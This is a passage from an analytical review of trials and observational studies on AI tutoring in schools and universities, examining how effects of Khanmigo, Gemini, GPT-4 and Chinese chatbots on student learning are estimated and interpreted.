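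A trial should match the groups on everything except ChatGPT if it is meant to support a claim about ChatGPT itself. A school that wants to know whether a package works better than its current lessons doesn't need such strict matching, since those lessons may well include less feedback and practice. In both cases, readers need to know what the comparison students did, which can be complicated even in a careful trial. A long trial of Khanmigo, for example, had a mixed comparison group.

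## Long trials in ordinary schools

Over two school years, students in Tennessee who did their remedial maths on Khan Academy, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available, gained slightly more than students in the usual remedial sessions. Most of the students with access to Khanmigo rarely talked to it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) estimate the difference at 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year and attribute it mainly to practice on the software. They believe theirs is the largest and longest experiment with an AI tutor in public schools so far.

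### Khanmigo in remedial maths

The trial ran from 2024 to 2026 in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County. Students in grades 6 to 8 who score low in maths attend small-group sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, scheduled daily. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy. Of the 53 clusters, each one grade in one school, 28 got the programme.

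Khan Academy used each student's latest test scores to set exercises at their level. Students could open Khanmigo with one click and type a question or choose a suggested prompt. Khanmigo replied with hints and questions instead of answers.

The other grades continued with their usual remedial maths. Four schools used no software in these sessions, four used only software, and the other ten mixed software with other instruction. The most common program was Waggle, which adapts to the student but has no chatbot. Attendance was 94% in both groups, so extra lesson time can't explain the gain, though it might explain the gain in Nigeria.

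The outcome was the score on the MAP maths test, which the district gives all students three times a year. Khan Academy also used MAP scores to choose exercises, so the practice may have suited this test particularly well. The researchers registered the Tennessee state test as a second main outcome, partly to check for this, but have not yet reported the results.

Students leave remedial maths when their scores improve, and by the final term 40% of the students in the analysis had left. Oreopoulos and Low kept these students in the analysis. If the programme works, it pushes more students over the exit threshold, so dropping those who left would remove its biggest successes. The data show signs of this problem. Among students still in remedial maths, those in the Khanmigo grades had started the term 0.09 SD behind the comparison students. In the full sample, the gap was half as large and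 could easily be due to chance.

### From percentile ranks to 0.14 SD

Students in the Khanmigo grades gained 1.3 national percentile ranks (about 0.04 SD) more per term than the comparison students. The estimate is borderline significant (p = 0.039 with the usual method and 0.051 with one designed for small numbers of clusters).

The annual figures come from a separate analysis that compares each student's year-end score with their score from just before their first remedial term that year.

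| School year | Effect on everyone assigned | Share of terms spent in remedial maths | Effect of participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 0.020 SD | 84% | 0.024 SD |
| 2025–26 | 0.084 SD | 61% | 0.142 SD |
| Both years | 0.062 SD | 72% | 0.089 SD |

The first column of effects is the intention-to-treat effect. Dividing it by the share of terms that students actually spent in remedial maths gives the effect of participation:

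0.084 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.14 SD

This calculation assumes that the programme has no effect in the terms after a student leaves. If former participants keep benefiting, some of the 0.084 comes from them, and 0.14 is too high.

Dividing also adds no new evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.084 runs from just above zero to 0.16, so the interval for the 0.14 runs from just above zero to about 0.27. The 0.14 comes from the better of the two years, and the difference between the years could easily be due to chance. The estimate for both years together is 0.09.

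Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, nevertheless treats 0.14 as the main result. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he argues that the lower figures understate the benefit because about two in five students had left the sessions and stopped using the programme. That is a good reason to report the effect of participation, but Khan describes the 0.14 as a comparison of students who stayed in remedial maths for the whole second year. The researchers avoided that comparison because students who leave may differ from those who stay. Instead, they rescaled the effect on all students to account for participation.

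The 0.14 isn't the effect of using Khanmigo either, since a student who attended every session but never opened the chat still counts as a participant. The better forecast for a district considering the programme is 0.06 to 0.08 SD, because its students will also leave remedial maths when they improve. That effect is modest on Kraft's scale, but the licence costs about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD and costs several thousand dollars.

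Press coverage has focused on how little students used the tutor. A newsletter from Chalkbeat, an education news site, stressed that most students were not engaging with Khanmigo productively, or at all. In LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, Susanna Loeb, who directs a tutoring research centre at Stanford, says that no solid research shows AI tutoring can work at scale in the United States. The Tennessee students did gain from the programme as a whole, which a reader of this coverage could easily miss, but its first-year effect was indistinguishable from zero and nobody can trace any of the gain to Khanmigo.

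A two-year trial also doesn't necessarily measure the effect of two years of tutoring. The researchers assigned the programme by grade, so students could move into or out of it as they got older, and the estimates describe gains within a term or a year. The first year's effect was too small for the researchers to tell whether it lasted over the summer. In an exploratory analysis of the second year, students new to the programme gained 0.22 SD, while returning students gained 0.09 SD. The novelty may have worn off, but the analysis covers a small, selected group of students, so the difference may mean little.

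### Practice or tutoring?

Students in the Khanmigo grades averaged 5.7 hours of practice on Khan Academy in the first year and 10.8 in the second. The second year's effect was 0.084 SD, or about 0.008 SD per hour. In an earlier study using the same test, Eames and colleagues estimated the gain from Khan Academy without AI at 0.0047 SD per hour on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that were best at turning practice into mastered skills. At those rates, 10.8 hours of practice without AI would raise scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD, a range that includes the second-year effect.

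The chat records also suggest that Khanmigo's contribution was small. Oreopoulos and Low matched messages to exercises for 563 students in the second year. Of these students, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student sent no message on two-thirds of practice days. Even when students made a mistake on an exercise, the median student asked for help only 17% of the time.

| What students sent | Share of messages |
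|---|---|
| A number or short phrase answering Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Few of the messages contained questions or reasoning, but the others may still have been useful. Khanmigo asks a lot of questions, and a student who types "48" in reply may have worked hard to get it. Most exercises, however, involved no conversation. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, and the share of exercises with a message did not detectably change.

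The researchers also looked for a link between chatting and progress among students who had the programme. Students who mastered more skills per week gained more on the test. Those who chatted more also gained slightly more, but this link disappeared when the researchers compared students who had mastered the same number of skills. That comparison could hide a real benefit, because if Khanmigo helps students master skills they would otherwise have failed, holding the number of mastered skills constant removes that benefit from the result.

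The tutor's effect is hard to separate from the effect of the practice, mainly because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. According to the trial's registration, Oreopoulos's *AI-Powered Tutoring* (2024), every student in the programme would get Khanmigo to give the trial the best chance of detecting an effect of the full package. This was a reasonable choice, because splitting a small gain between the tutor and the software would have required a far larger trial. By the registration's calculation, 66 clusters could reliably detect an effect of 0.17 SD, and the full package had less than half that effect.

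Without that group, Khanmigo's effect has to be estimated mainly by comparison with Eames and colleagues' study, which gives only a rough answer. The 95% confidence interval for the second-year return runs from about zero to 0.015 SD per hour, so Khanmigo could have added as much as the software did, or made things slightly worse. Eames and colleagues also found that weaker students gain less per hour of practice. All the students in the trial were in remedial maths, so the software alone might have given them less than the average return, in which case Khanmigo would account for more of the gain. But supervised daily sessions could also have made the practice more effective. And each hour on Khan Academy replaced other remedial maths, often on similar software, so the return is the gain over what students would have learned from that.

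Practice is still the most plausible explanation for most of the gain, as the researchers concluded, because a tutor that students rarely consult is unlikely to have a large average effect. Khanmigo could still help the students who do consult it. In the four-group trial of practice software with and without an AI tutor, in the same district, the AI made students more likely to get the next question right after a mistake (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*).

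### The same kind of software without the AI

A large trial in rural China included a type of group that the Tennessee trial lacked. In *Putting AI to the Test*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 315 primary-school classes, with 8,647 students, to three groups. One group used software in which AI tailored the lessons to each student, another used software that wasn't personalized, and the third did other educational activities without either program. The AI version did not significantly raise achievement, and the estimates were precise enough to exclude all but trivial gains. Among students in the middle third of prior achievement, it may have done worse than the ordinary software.

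The programme ran from April to June 2021, well before ChatGPT, according to the trial's registration (Loyalka, *Adaptive versus Non-adaptive EdTech*, 2021). Its "AI" was adaptive practice, not a tutor that students could talk to, so the result is weak evidence about Khanmigo. It is more relevant to the Taipei trial, in which an algorithm that chose each student's problems raised scores by 0.15 SD. The Taipei algorithm could also draw on students' conversations with a chatbot, and its users were older and learning a new subject. Any of these differences might explain why personalization helped in Taipei but not in rural China.

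### When students don't log on

Khanmigo was attached to required practice, but many children never opened the AI reading tutor studied in *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports two trials with 355 children in total, one in an after-school programme for grades 1 to 5 and one during the school day for grades 1 to 3. All the children had the AI tutor and were supposed to use it in two 30-minute sessions a week. A randomly chosen group also had a human tutor, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. The human tutors were after-school staff in one district and middle-school students in the other.

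| | After school | During school |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used the AI tutor, without human support | 61% | 53% |
| Minutes per week, without human support | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes per week with a human tutor | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| Difference in reading score with a human tutor | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

The AI tutor's maker says students typically start to benefit at about 30 minutes of use a week. Children without human support averaged less than a fifth of that. In weeks when they logged on, they used it for a reasonable time (13 minutes after school and 26 during school), but most weeks they didn't log on at all.

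Human tutors increased use even though their check-ins took up about half of each session. Children read 71% more stories in one district and 80% more in the other, but from a low starting point. In the after-school programme, the 71% increase was an extra fifth of a story per week, and the extra reading time was about 22 minutes over the whole programme. Neither difference in reading scores was distinguishable from zero, and a measurable gain would have been surprising with so little extra reading.

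These trials can't show whether the AI tutor teaches reading, because every child had access to it. In *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, Robinson told Chalkbeat, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," where dosage means how much students use a tool. The trials do show that access alone can lead to very little use, even when a school sets time aside. Local conditions probably matter a lot, since children at one small site averaged 18 minutes a week without a human tutor and 27 with one. Nobody knows why children at the other sites used it so little. Some may have found it dull, and some teachers may have preferred to spend the time on something else.

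### Scheduled lessons with Gemini

Use was far higher in Sierra Leone, where teachers built the AI into their lessons. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial that its LearnLM team ran there with Fab AI, an organisation that works on educational technology for disadvantaged learners. The researchers randomly assigned half of the maths classes within each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of the Gemini chatbot, in two of their four weekly lessons. The trial covered 48 classes in 12 schools, and 1,423 students took both the first and the final test.

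The teacher introduced the topic and wrote prompts to start the conversation, so students didn't have to decide whether to seek help. Students then worked with Gemini in pairs, one typing and the other taking notes, before the class discussed what they had learned. Teachers in both groups had the same day of training, so the training alone can't explain the difference in scores. But the trial measured the combined effect of Gemini, the pair work, the lesson plan and the devices.

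Google had asked for 12 hours of use over eight weeks. Classes averaged about 15 hours, and 69% of students reached 12. Assignment to Gemini raised scores by 0.258 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. The classes with Gemini had started slightly behind. Without adjusting for earlier scores, the estimated effect is 0.22 SD and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Google also estimates that completing 12 hours raised scores by 0.38 SD. This is roughly the effect on everyone divided by the share who reached the target:

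0.258 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.37 SD

The calculation assumes that Gemini did nothing for a student with 11 hours of use. It attributes any benefit such students received to those who reached 12 hours, which makes the figure too high. A second estimate in the same report uses every hour and finds 0.016 SD per hour, or about 0.2 SD for 12 hours. It assumes that every hour adds the same benefit, which is also unlikely to be exactly true but is more plausible than a benefit that begins at hour 12. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost two, even though they use the same students and random assignment. The intention-to-treat effect of 0.258 SD does not depend on either assumption.

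The average effect also combines very different results for the two grades. The effect was about 0.35 SD in grade 8 but slightly negative (−0.08) in grade 7. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so a few unusual classes could partly explain the difference. Students who began with stronger maths also gained more, which is a problem because Google hopes the tool will help those who are behind.

### The 5 percent problem

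Google was surprised by the high use, because voluntary take-up of new educational tools is often around 5%. Oreopoulos and Low describe a related pattern in evaluations of learning software, where the largest reported effects often come from the small minority of students who choose to use a program heavily. Laurence Holt named this the "5 percent problem" in a 2024 article.

Even if such an effect is real, the average effect of adopting the software can be tiny. Suppose that only 5% of the students in Sierra Leone had completed 12 hours, that each of them gained the full 0.38 SD, and that the rest gained nothing. The average effect would have been:

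0.38 × 0.05 = 0.019 SD

That is less than a tenth of the effect found in the trial, where 69% of students reached 12 hours, and well below the 0.05 SD that Kraft calls small. The company could still report 0.38 SD for students who used the program as recommended, but a school that expected the same gain for all its students would be disappointed.

The effect reported for heavy users may also reflect who chooses to use the program. In Robinson and colleagues' trials, children who used the AI tutor were more likely to be strong readers already and less likely to be receiving special education.

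Random assignment solves this problem for the students whose use it changes, but other students might not gain the same amount. Students who readily use a tutor may benefit from it most. If a school pushes reluctant students to use it for the same number of hours, they may click through the exercises and learn much less. In that case, raising use from 5% to 50% would produce less than ten times the average gain.

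How a trial measures use also matters. The Tennessee programme did well on the usual measure, minutes on the platform, with students practising for about half an hour a week in compulsory sessions. But these sessions did not get students to talk to Khanmigo, so minutes alone would have wrongly suggested that they received substantial AI tutoring. In Sierra Leone, the scheduled activity was the conversation with the AI.

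Scheduling required support that a school buying licences might not get. In Sierra Leone, each of the 12 schools had a monitor on site throughout the trial who charged the devices, fixed technical problems and reported cancelled lessons. If a ministry adopted Gemini without the monitors, fewer students might reach 12 hours, and neither the 0.38 nor the 0.258 SD would be a reliable forecast of the effect.

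## University trials of access to an AI tutor

In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland gave an AI study assistant to a random half of the instructors in a trial. Their students' final grades were 0.37 SD lower than grades in other sections of the same courses, but only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If the loss is real, offering a tutor can harm students who don't use it. But the difference may be due to chance in which instructors got the assistant.

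### The Maryland assistant

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, wanted the assistant studied before it went to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Liu, Christian and colleagues, who ran the fractions experiments) reports the results for 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same course, or similar ones, and randomized within each group, to avoid comparing biology grades with English grades.

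The assistant ran on GPT-4o and searched course materials that the instructor had selected to answer each question. Instructors could choose between a direct mode, which gave answers, and a tutor mode, which guided students towards them. Direct mode was the default, and only two instructors had tutor mode on at the end of term, so the trial barely tested guardrails. Students in both groups could also use other AI tools on their own (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*), so the trial did not compare AI with no AI.

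The main estimates compare sections of the same course.

| Outcome | Effect of access |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 SD |
| Page views on the course site | −0.37 SD |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 SD |
| Participation in online activities | −0.90 SD |

Participation here means discussion posts, submitted assignments and quizzes. The grade loss of 0.37 SD is nearly twice Kraft's threshold for a large effect, though Palmer describes the losses as marginal. Activity on the course site fell by about as much in the full sample, which also includes instructors whose courses were similar but not identical.

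The full-sample grade estimate is less certain. It is −0.27 SD in the working paper and −0.29 SD in a conference version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues), where it is significant only at the 10% level. Effects on homework scores were null or negative. In the Turkish and Munich trials, AI greatly improved the work students did with it, so the lack of a similar gain at Maryland suggests that the assistant did little of the Maryland students' homework.

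The estimated grade loss was more than twice as large among first-generation students (those whose parents did not go to college) as among other students. This difference would be important if it held up, but the researchers found little other evidence that effects differed between groups, and comparing several groups can easily produce one large difference by chance.

Of the requests students made, 73.8% sought information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. That 0.7% is about 24 of the 3,460 requests reported in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a newsletter article strongly critical of AI in schools. The largest category combines requests for solutions with requests for explanations, so it does not by itself show that students wanted an answer machine, as the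 article claims. The Middlebury students who mainly asked ChatGPT for explanations and feedback did well on later tests.

### How an offer could lower grades

Liu, Sweet and colleagues suggest that the assistant displaced other course activity. Some displacement is harmless, as when a student asks the assistant when an essay is due instead of checking the course page. Displacement is more serious if students skip quizzes or stop posting in discussions because they can always ask the assistant later. In a survey, students who used the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same courses to report asking their instructors fewer questions and sending them fewer messages. This is only weak evidence of displacement, because users and non-users may have already differed in this way.

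Displacement among users can't explain losses of this size. If the whole effect on grades came from the 15% who used the assistant, each of them would have lost, on average:

0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.9 SD

That would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 3rd percentile, and about 40% of users had only one session. For participation, the same calculation gives a loss of 6 SD, which is not credible. Most of the fall must have come from students who never opened the assistant. Even if users' participation had fallen by a full SD, non-users' participation would have had to fall by 0.88 SD to produce the average:

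(0.15 × 1) + (0.85 × 0.88) ≈ 0.90 SD

L O L G O P reports that grades were lower among non-users too, and that the assistant's presence may have made AI use seem more expected or permissible. A student who sees an official chatbot on the course page might decide that using ChatGPT for the weekly quiz is fine. Instructors who expect the assistant to answer routine questions might also set fewer online activities or spend less time on the discussion board. The board also becomes less useful to everyone when a few regular contributors stop posting.

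These would all be real effects of offering the assistant, so they belong in the intention-to-treat effect, but they would invalidate the usual estimate of the effect of participation.

### Bartanen's critique

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that many of the paper's main claims are unsupported or wrong. Bartanen, an education professor, admires the trial's ambition and the paper's thorough description of it, but objects to how the paper interprets the results. Students used the chatbot mostly in one or two science and technology courses, almost never in most of the others, and mainly around exam dates. They mostly asked it one-off questions in its direct mode, which Bartanen does not count as tutoring.

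Bartanen would expect an effect of about zero because students used the assistant so little. Large losses therefore lack "face validity", meaning that they seem implausible, and a reader could reasonably dismiss them for that reason alone. If the losses are real, being assigned the assistant must have affected students in some way other than through their use of it.

Bartanen is right that use of the assistant can't have caused most of the loss, and the abstract should have mentioned how few students used it. But low use isn't enough reason to dismiss the result, because it doesn't bias a comparison between randomly assigned groups. It only limits what could have caused a difference. A change in how instructors ran their courses, for example, could have caused a loss even if no student opened the assistant. Comparing losses across courses offers a rough check. Losses caused by using the assistant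 should be largest in the one or two courses where students used it, whereas losses caused by its mere presence could appear in any course.

The researchers do not seem to have replied publicly to Bartanen. Rice, who is also a co-author, had already told Palmer that "we don't have clear findings from the study", and the university has put wider release on hold. The conference version, which is undated, is worded a little more carefully than the working paper. Its title refers to "access to" a tutor, and its abstract uses "reduce" where the working paper uses "displace" to describe a tutor's possible effect on engagement. "Reduce" fits the evidence better because the trial measured a fall in activity but did not show what, if anything, replaced it.

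### Grades from thirty instructors

The more basic problem is that the trial randomized only 30 instructors, who also set the grades. Instructors teaching the same course can differ a lot in how generously they mark. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, measured in SDs of student grades. With 15 instructors in each group, the gap between the groups' average grades would have a standard error of:

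0.4 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 0.15 SD

A gap of 0.29 SD or more would then arise about one time in 20 even if the assistant had no effect. The 0.4 is only an illustration, but differences in marking don't have to be extreme to produce a gap like Maryland's. The researchers consider the comparison between sections of the same course their clearest evidence because it removes differences between hard and easy courses. But it doesn't remove differences between strict and lenient instructors, and with fewer instructors in each comparison, those differences are less likely to average out.

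Participation has the same weakness. An instructor who posts a quiz every week will record far more participation than one who posts three in a term, regardless of how interested the students are. If a few instructors who rely heavily on the course site happened to be in the comparison group, participation would look much lower in the group with the assistant.

Grades are also hard to interpret as a measure of learning. A final grade can mix unassisted work, such as exams that students sit alone, with homework they may have done using any AI tool and marks for participation. Where quizzes and discussion posts earn marks, a fall in participation directly lowers the grade even if students know just as much at the end, so the lower grades may partly reflect the lower participation.

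Instructors also knew whether their students had the assistant, and one who suspected that AI had written an essay might have marked it down. An instructor who gave a fixed share of the class each grade would report about the same average however much the class had learned. The Turkish trial avoided these problems by having outsiders mark a closed-book exam blind. At Maryland, a shared final exam for sections of the same course, also marked blind by outsiders, would have measured what students had learned much better.

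### GPT-4 in an online coding class

When a trial assigns access to individual students, its results don't depend on which instructors get the tool. *The GPT Surprise*, by Nie, Chandak and colleagues, reports a trial of this kind from spring 2023 in Code in Place, a free six-week programming class run online from Stanford. The trial included 5,831 students from 146 countries who were still active after the first week. The researchers gave 3,581 of them a chat page running GPT-4 and announced it by email at the start of week 4. The other 2,250 got neither the page nor the email. The researchers included the homework assignments in the chatbot's prompt so that it would not easily give away the answers.

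Nine days after the announcement, all the students could take an optional four-hour exam. By then only 14.2% of those with access had used the chatbot, almost the same share as at Maryland. Low use is common when a tool is optional. The Tennessee students also made little use of Khanmigo, though about half of the Chilean students used GPT-UAI without any encouragement.

Of the students offered GPT-4, 44.1% took the exam, compared with 48.4% of the others, a difference of 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 6.9). The two groups had completed homework at similar rates before the announcement, but in the last week 45.2% of the students offered GPT-4 completed it, compared with 49.8% of the others. The lower rates surprised the researchers because other new features they had tried in the same class had raised engagement.

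Yet Nie and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4 raised exam scores by 6.9 percentage points among the students who adopted it. The offer can have reduced exam-taking overall while GPT-4 helped adopters, because the two effects are mostly on different people. Adopters were keen students, and 62.4% of them took the exam, compared with 41.1% of those who were offered GPT-4 but didn't use it. If using GPT-4 made no difference to whether adopters took the exam, the offer must have lowered exam-taking among everyone else from about 46% to 41%. For adopters to account for the whole drop, about 93% of them would have had to take the exam without GPT-4, nearly twice the rate in the comparison group. So the offer probably discouraged many students who never tried GPT-4 from taking the exam.

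Why it did so is unclear. One theory is that the announcement made programming jobs look less secure. Exam-taking fell most among students aged 23 to 40 and those who already had some coding experience, the people most likely to be looking for such jobs. But the direct evidence is thin. Among the students offered GPT-4, 43.4% of those who had joined the class to get a programming job took the exam, compared with 44.7% of the rest. The difference is tiny, and we can't attribute it to the offer without the same figures for the comparison group.

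Other students may have distrusted AI, or felt discouraged by a program that could easily do what they found hard. The researchers also suggest that some students may have left to learn from the public version of ChatGPT, in which case they might have learned just as much. In a survey after the course, about 2% of respondents said they had used ChatGPT outside the class, but those who had left for ChatGPT were presumably the least likely to answer.

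In the poorest countries, the offer seemed to increase exam participation instead, with 42.3% of students with access taking the exam, compared with 27.5% of those without it. Only 180 students came from these countries, and the difference is not statistically significant once the researchers correct for the number of comparisons they made.

### Missing exam scores

More than half of the students had no exam score, and the offer of access to the AI tutor changed which students had one. The estimated effect on scores therefore depends on what the researchers assume about the students without scores.

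| Treatment of missing scores | Effect of the offer (points out of 100) | Effect of using GPT-4 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | +0.9 | +4.5 (−0.3 to 9.7) |
| Predicted by a statistical model | +0.7 | +6.9 (0.3 to 14.1) |
| Counted as zero | −3.3 | Not reported |

Leaving out the missing students treats exam-taking as if it were random. It probably wasn't. The fall from 48.4% to 44.1% means that about 9% of the students who would normally have taken the exam did not take it after the offer, assuming that the offer only put students off. Suppose that these students would have averaged 76, ten points below the comparison group's 86.1. Removing them from the comparison group would raise its average to:

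(86.1 − 0.09 × 76) ÷ 0.91 ≈ 87.1

The students offered GPT-4 averaged 87.0. Their whole advantage could come from weaker students skipping the exam rather than from extra learning. If the students who skipped it were stronger than average, the true benefit would be larger than it looks. Students who had access but never used GPT-4 also scored slightly higher than the comparison group (86.6). That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is also what we would expect if some weaker students had skipped the exam.

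The second method uses a statistical model to predict each missing score from facts such as the student's coding experience and earlier activity in the class. It assumes that, among students who are similar on these measures, those who skipped the exam would have done as well as those who took it. That is more reasonable than treating exam-taking as random, but two students with the same record may differ in how much they understood that week, and the one who understood less is more likely to skip a four-hour exam.

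Counting missing scores as zero reverses the result. Nie and colleagues reject this method because a student who skips an optional exam probably knows something. They are right if the aim is to measure knowledge, since the zeros mainly reflect the fall in exam-taking. But in a course where a missed exam earns a zero, the −3.3 would be the effect on students' marks.

The effect of using GPT-4 comes from the usual adjustment for take-up. Adopters took the exam more often than others, so the divisor is their share of the exam-takers who had been offered GPT-4, about 20%:

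0.91 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 4.5 points

This step magnifies small errors in the estimated effect of the offer fivefold. With the model's predictions, the divisor is 14.2%, the share of all students offered GPT-4 who used it, and simple division gives 4.7 points. The reported 6.9 points is higher, presumably because of how the researchers fitted the prediction model. Either way, the evidence for a benefit is weak. The 90% interval around 6.9 barely excludes zero, and the result is not significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons.

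The division also assumes that the offer affected exam scores only through use of GPT-4. The researchers consider this assumption reasonable for exam scores. But the offer seems to have changed the behaviour of many students who never used the chatbot, including whether they did the homework that would have prepared them for the exam. Dividing would understate the benefit to adopters if the offer lowered those students' scores, and overstate it if the offer kept weaker students away from the exam.

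The exam was not a secure test of unassisted performance. The researchers found no exam questions in students' conversations with their chatbot, but they could not check whether students used ChatGPT. Half of the exam-takers scored about 96 or higher, so the exam also left good students little room to score higher.

The effect on exam-taking is much more certain, because the researchers know whether each student took the exam. This effect makes it more plausible that an unused chatbot lowered engagement at Maryland. But a fall of 4.3 percentage points in this yes-or-no outcome is only about 0.09 SD, a tenth of the fall in participation at Maryland. One would expect the larger effect in the free class, where students could leave without penalty, rather than in courses that count towards a degree.

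*A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* compared students in an introductory marketing course who had an AI tutor built on course materials with students who got conventional teaching. The two groups did not differ significantly in academic performance, interest in the course or confidence.

Maryland's much larger losses could still be real if its instructors changed their teaching. Such a change would have affected only the students whose instructors had the assistant, whereas in Code in Place it would have affected both groups, because students with and without GPT-4 took the same class. Records of how many quizzes and discussions each Maryland instructor set that term and the term before could show whether their teaching changed.

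## Observational studies of AI homework use

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) compared secondary-school students in one Chinese county who chose to start using AI chatbots at different times with students who never used them. When students started using chatbots, their homework marks rose, they spent less time on homework, and their marks in closed-book exams fell sharply. Observational studies like this one can follow tools that students choose themselves and use at home, in every subject, for years. No trial has yet done all of this. But students who take up AI may differ from those who don't in ways that would have changed their marks anyway.

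### Thirty months in one county

The county is in central China and has more than a million people. In June 2025, its education bureau asked 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 when they had first used generative AI. The bureau also supplied 30 months of exam marks. For most of the students, it also supplied homework marks and the times they opened and submitted each weekend assignment. Hardly anyone used AI in September 2022. By June 2025, about 80% did, mostly Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

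| Outcome | Estimated effect of taking up AI | Time since first use |
|---|---|---|
| Homework marks | +18% | 6 to 10 months |
| Time per assignment | 64 to 45 minutes | 6 to 10 months |
| Monthly closed-book exams | −20% | 6 to 10 months |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | Two years or more |
| University entrance exam | −18% | Two years or more |

The percentages are shares of the average mark among students not using AI.

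### How difference-in-differences works

A fall in students' marks after they start using AI proves little, because the exams may have become harder. A gap between users and non-users proves little either, because the users may always have been weaker. Strömberg and colleagues therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts one group's change from the other's:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (never-adopters after − never-adopters before)

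Suppose the average mark without AI is 100. Students who started using AI in March average 100 in February and 80 in September. Over the same months, students who never use AI go from 100 to 99 because the September exam is slightly harder. The estimated effect is:

(80 − 100) − (99 − 100) = −19

The method compares each group's marks with its own earlier marks, so lasting differences between the groups do not affect the estimate. A harder exam does not affect it either, if it lowers everyone's marks equally. The researchers made this comparison separately for each group of students who started in the same month, then averaged the results.

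The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without AI, the adopters' marks would have changed by the same amount as the never-adopters' marks. Nobody can observe this directly, but earlier marks offer a partial check. In the ten months before adoption, the two groups' exam averages moved together and differed by only about 0.2%. The groups were also similar in family income, sex and earlier results. This makes it unlikely that they would have slowly drifted apart without AI, but something else in a student's life could still change in the same month that they start using it.

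### Other causes of the fall

The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives an example of such a change from parts of China, where many parents leave to work elsewhere and their children's marks drop. If those children also turn to chatbots for help, researchers could mistakenly attribute the lower marks to AI instead of the parents' absence.

Strömberg and colleagues reply that marks almost never fall this far without AI. They found only five non-users whose average dropped by more than 20% over six months. Few students used AI in 2022 and 2023, so the non-users in those years would have included many students in trouble, even if others in trouble had turned to AI and dropped out of the count. Such shocks are therefore unlikely to explain most of the loss.

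The non-users' marks are surprisingly steady, though, given that teachers write new exams every month and teenagers fall ill, quarrel with friends and lose interest. Another count in the paper, covering 212,370 comparisons unaffected by AI, includes only four drops of 12% or more. Both counts imply this steadiness, but they don't quite agree with each other. A replication in another county would help.

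Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, points to other weaknesses: students reported their own AI use, and the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. Errors in when students said they started using AI probably matter less than they seem to. If students had reported starting later than they did, their marks would have begun to fall before the reported date, and they didn't. If they had reported starting earlier than they did, the loss would only seem to build more slowly. Students who used AI but denied it would be in the comparison group, which would make the loss look smaller. The loss was about 23% on county-wide exams that were the same in every school, so it doesn't depend on how individual teachers set their tests.

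The pattern across subjects is harder to explain. Exam marks fell by 27% in social science subjects, 22% in science and maths, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. But students reported using AI mostly for maths (66%) and English (55%), and only 30 to 40% used it for any other subject. With about 80% of students using AI at all, at most half of the adopters used it for politics or geography. If only those students lost marks in social science, they would have lost, on average, at least:

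27% ÷ 0.5 = 54%

That is hard to believe. Perhaps the survey missed a lot of AI use, or students who outsource their maths homework also stop working in other subjects. The remaining possibility is that something besides AI lowered the adopters' marks in all subjects.

The losses rose with use, from 5% among students who reported up to an hour of AI use a week to 30% among those who reported five hours or more. This pattern is consistent with AI causing the losses, but students chose how much to use it, and those who were giving up on school may have used it most.

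### Why the loss is 1.4 SD

The 20% fall in monthly exam marks equals 1.4 SD. The World Bank calls this extraordinarily large and compares it with the 0.31 SD gain in the Nigerian after-school trial. Strömberg and colleagues explain that their exam measure averages seven to nine subjects. A student who does badly in physics may do well in history, so the averages vary only about half as much between students as marks in a single subject do. Dividing by a smaller spread gives a larger effect:

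all subjects: 20 ÷ 14.7 ≈ 1.4 SD

maths alone: 22 ÷ 26.2 ≈ 0.84 SD

The maths figure is the fairer comparison with the trials, most of which test one subject. The loss is still large: 0.84 SD would take a student from the middle of the group to about the 20th percentile, and is more than four times the loss from the plain chatbot in the Turkish trial (0.19 SD). The researchers point out that the two losses are similar as percentages (22% and 17%), but the Turkish percentage is high partly because that exam was so hard.

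Averaging also explains less than it seems to. The standard deviation of 14.7 is larger because it includes students whose marks had already fallen after they took up AI. In September 2022, when almost nobody used AI, the standard deviation among students who never adopted it was about 10. Dividing the loss by that figure would make it about 2 SD.

### Do short studies understate the loss?

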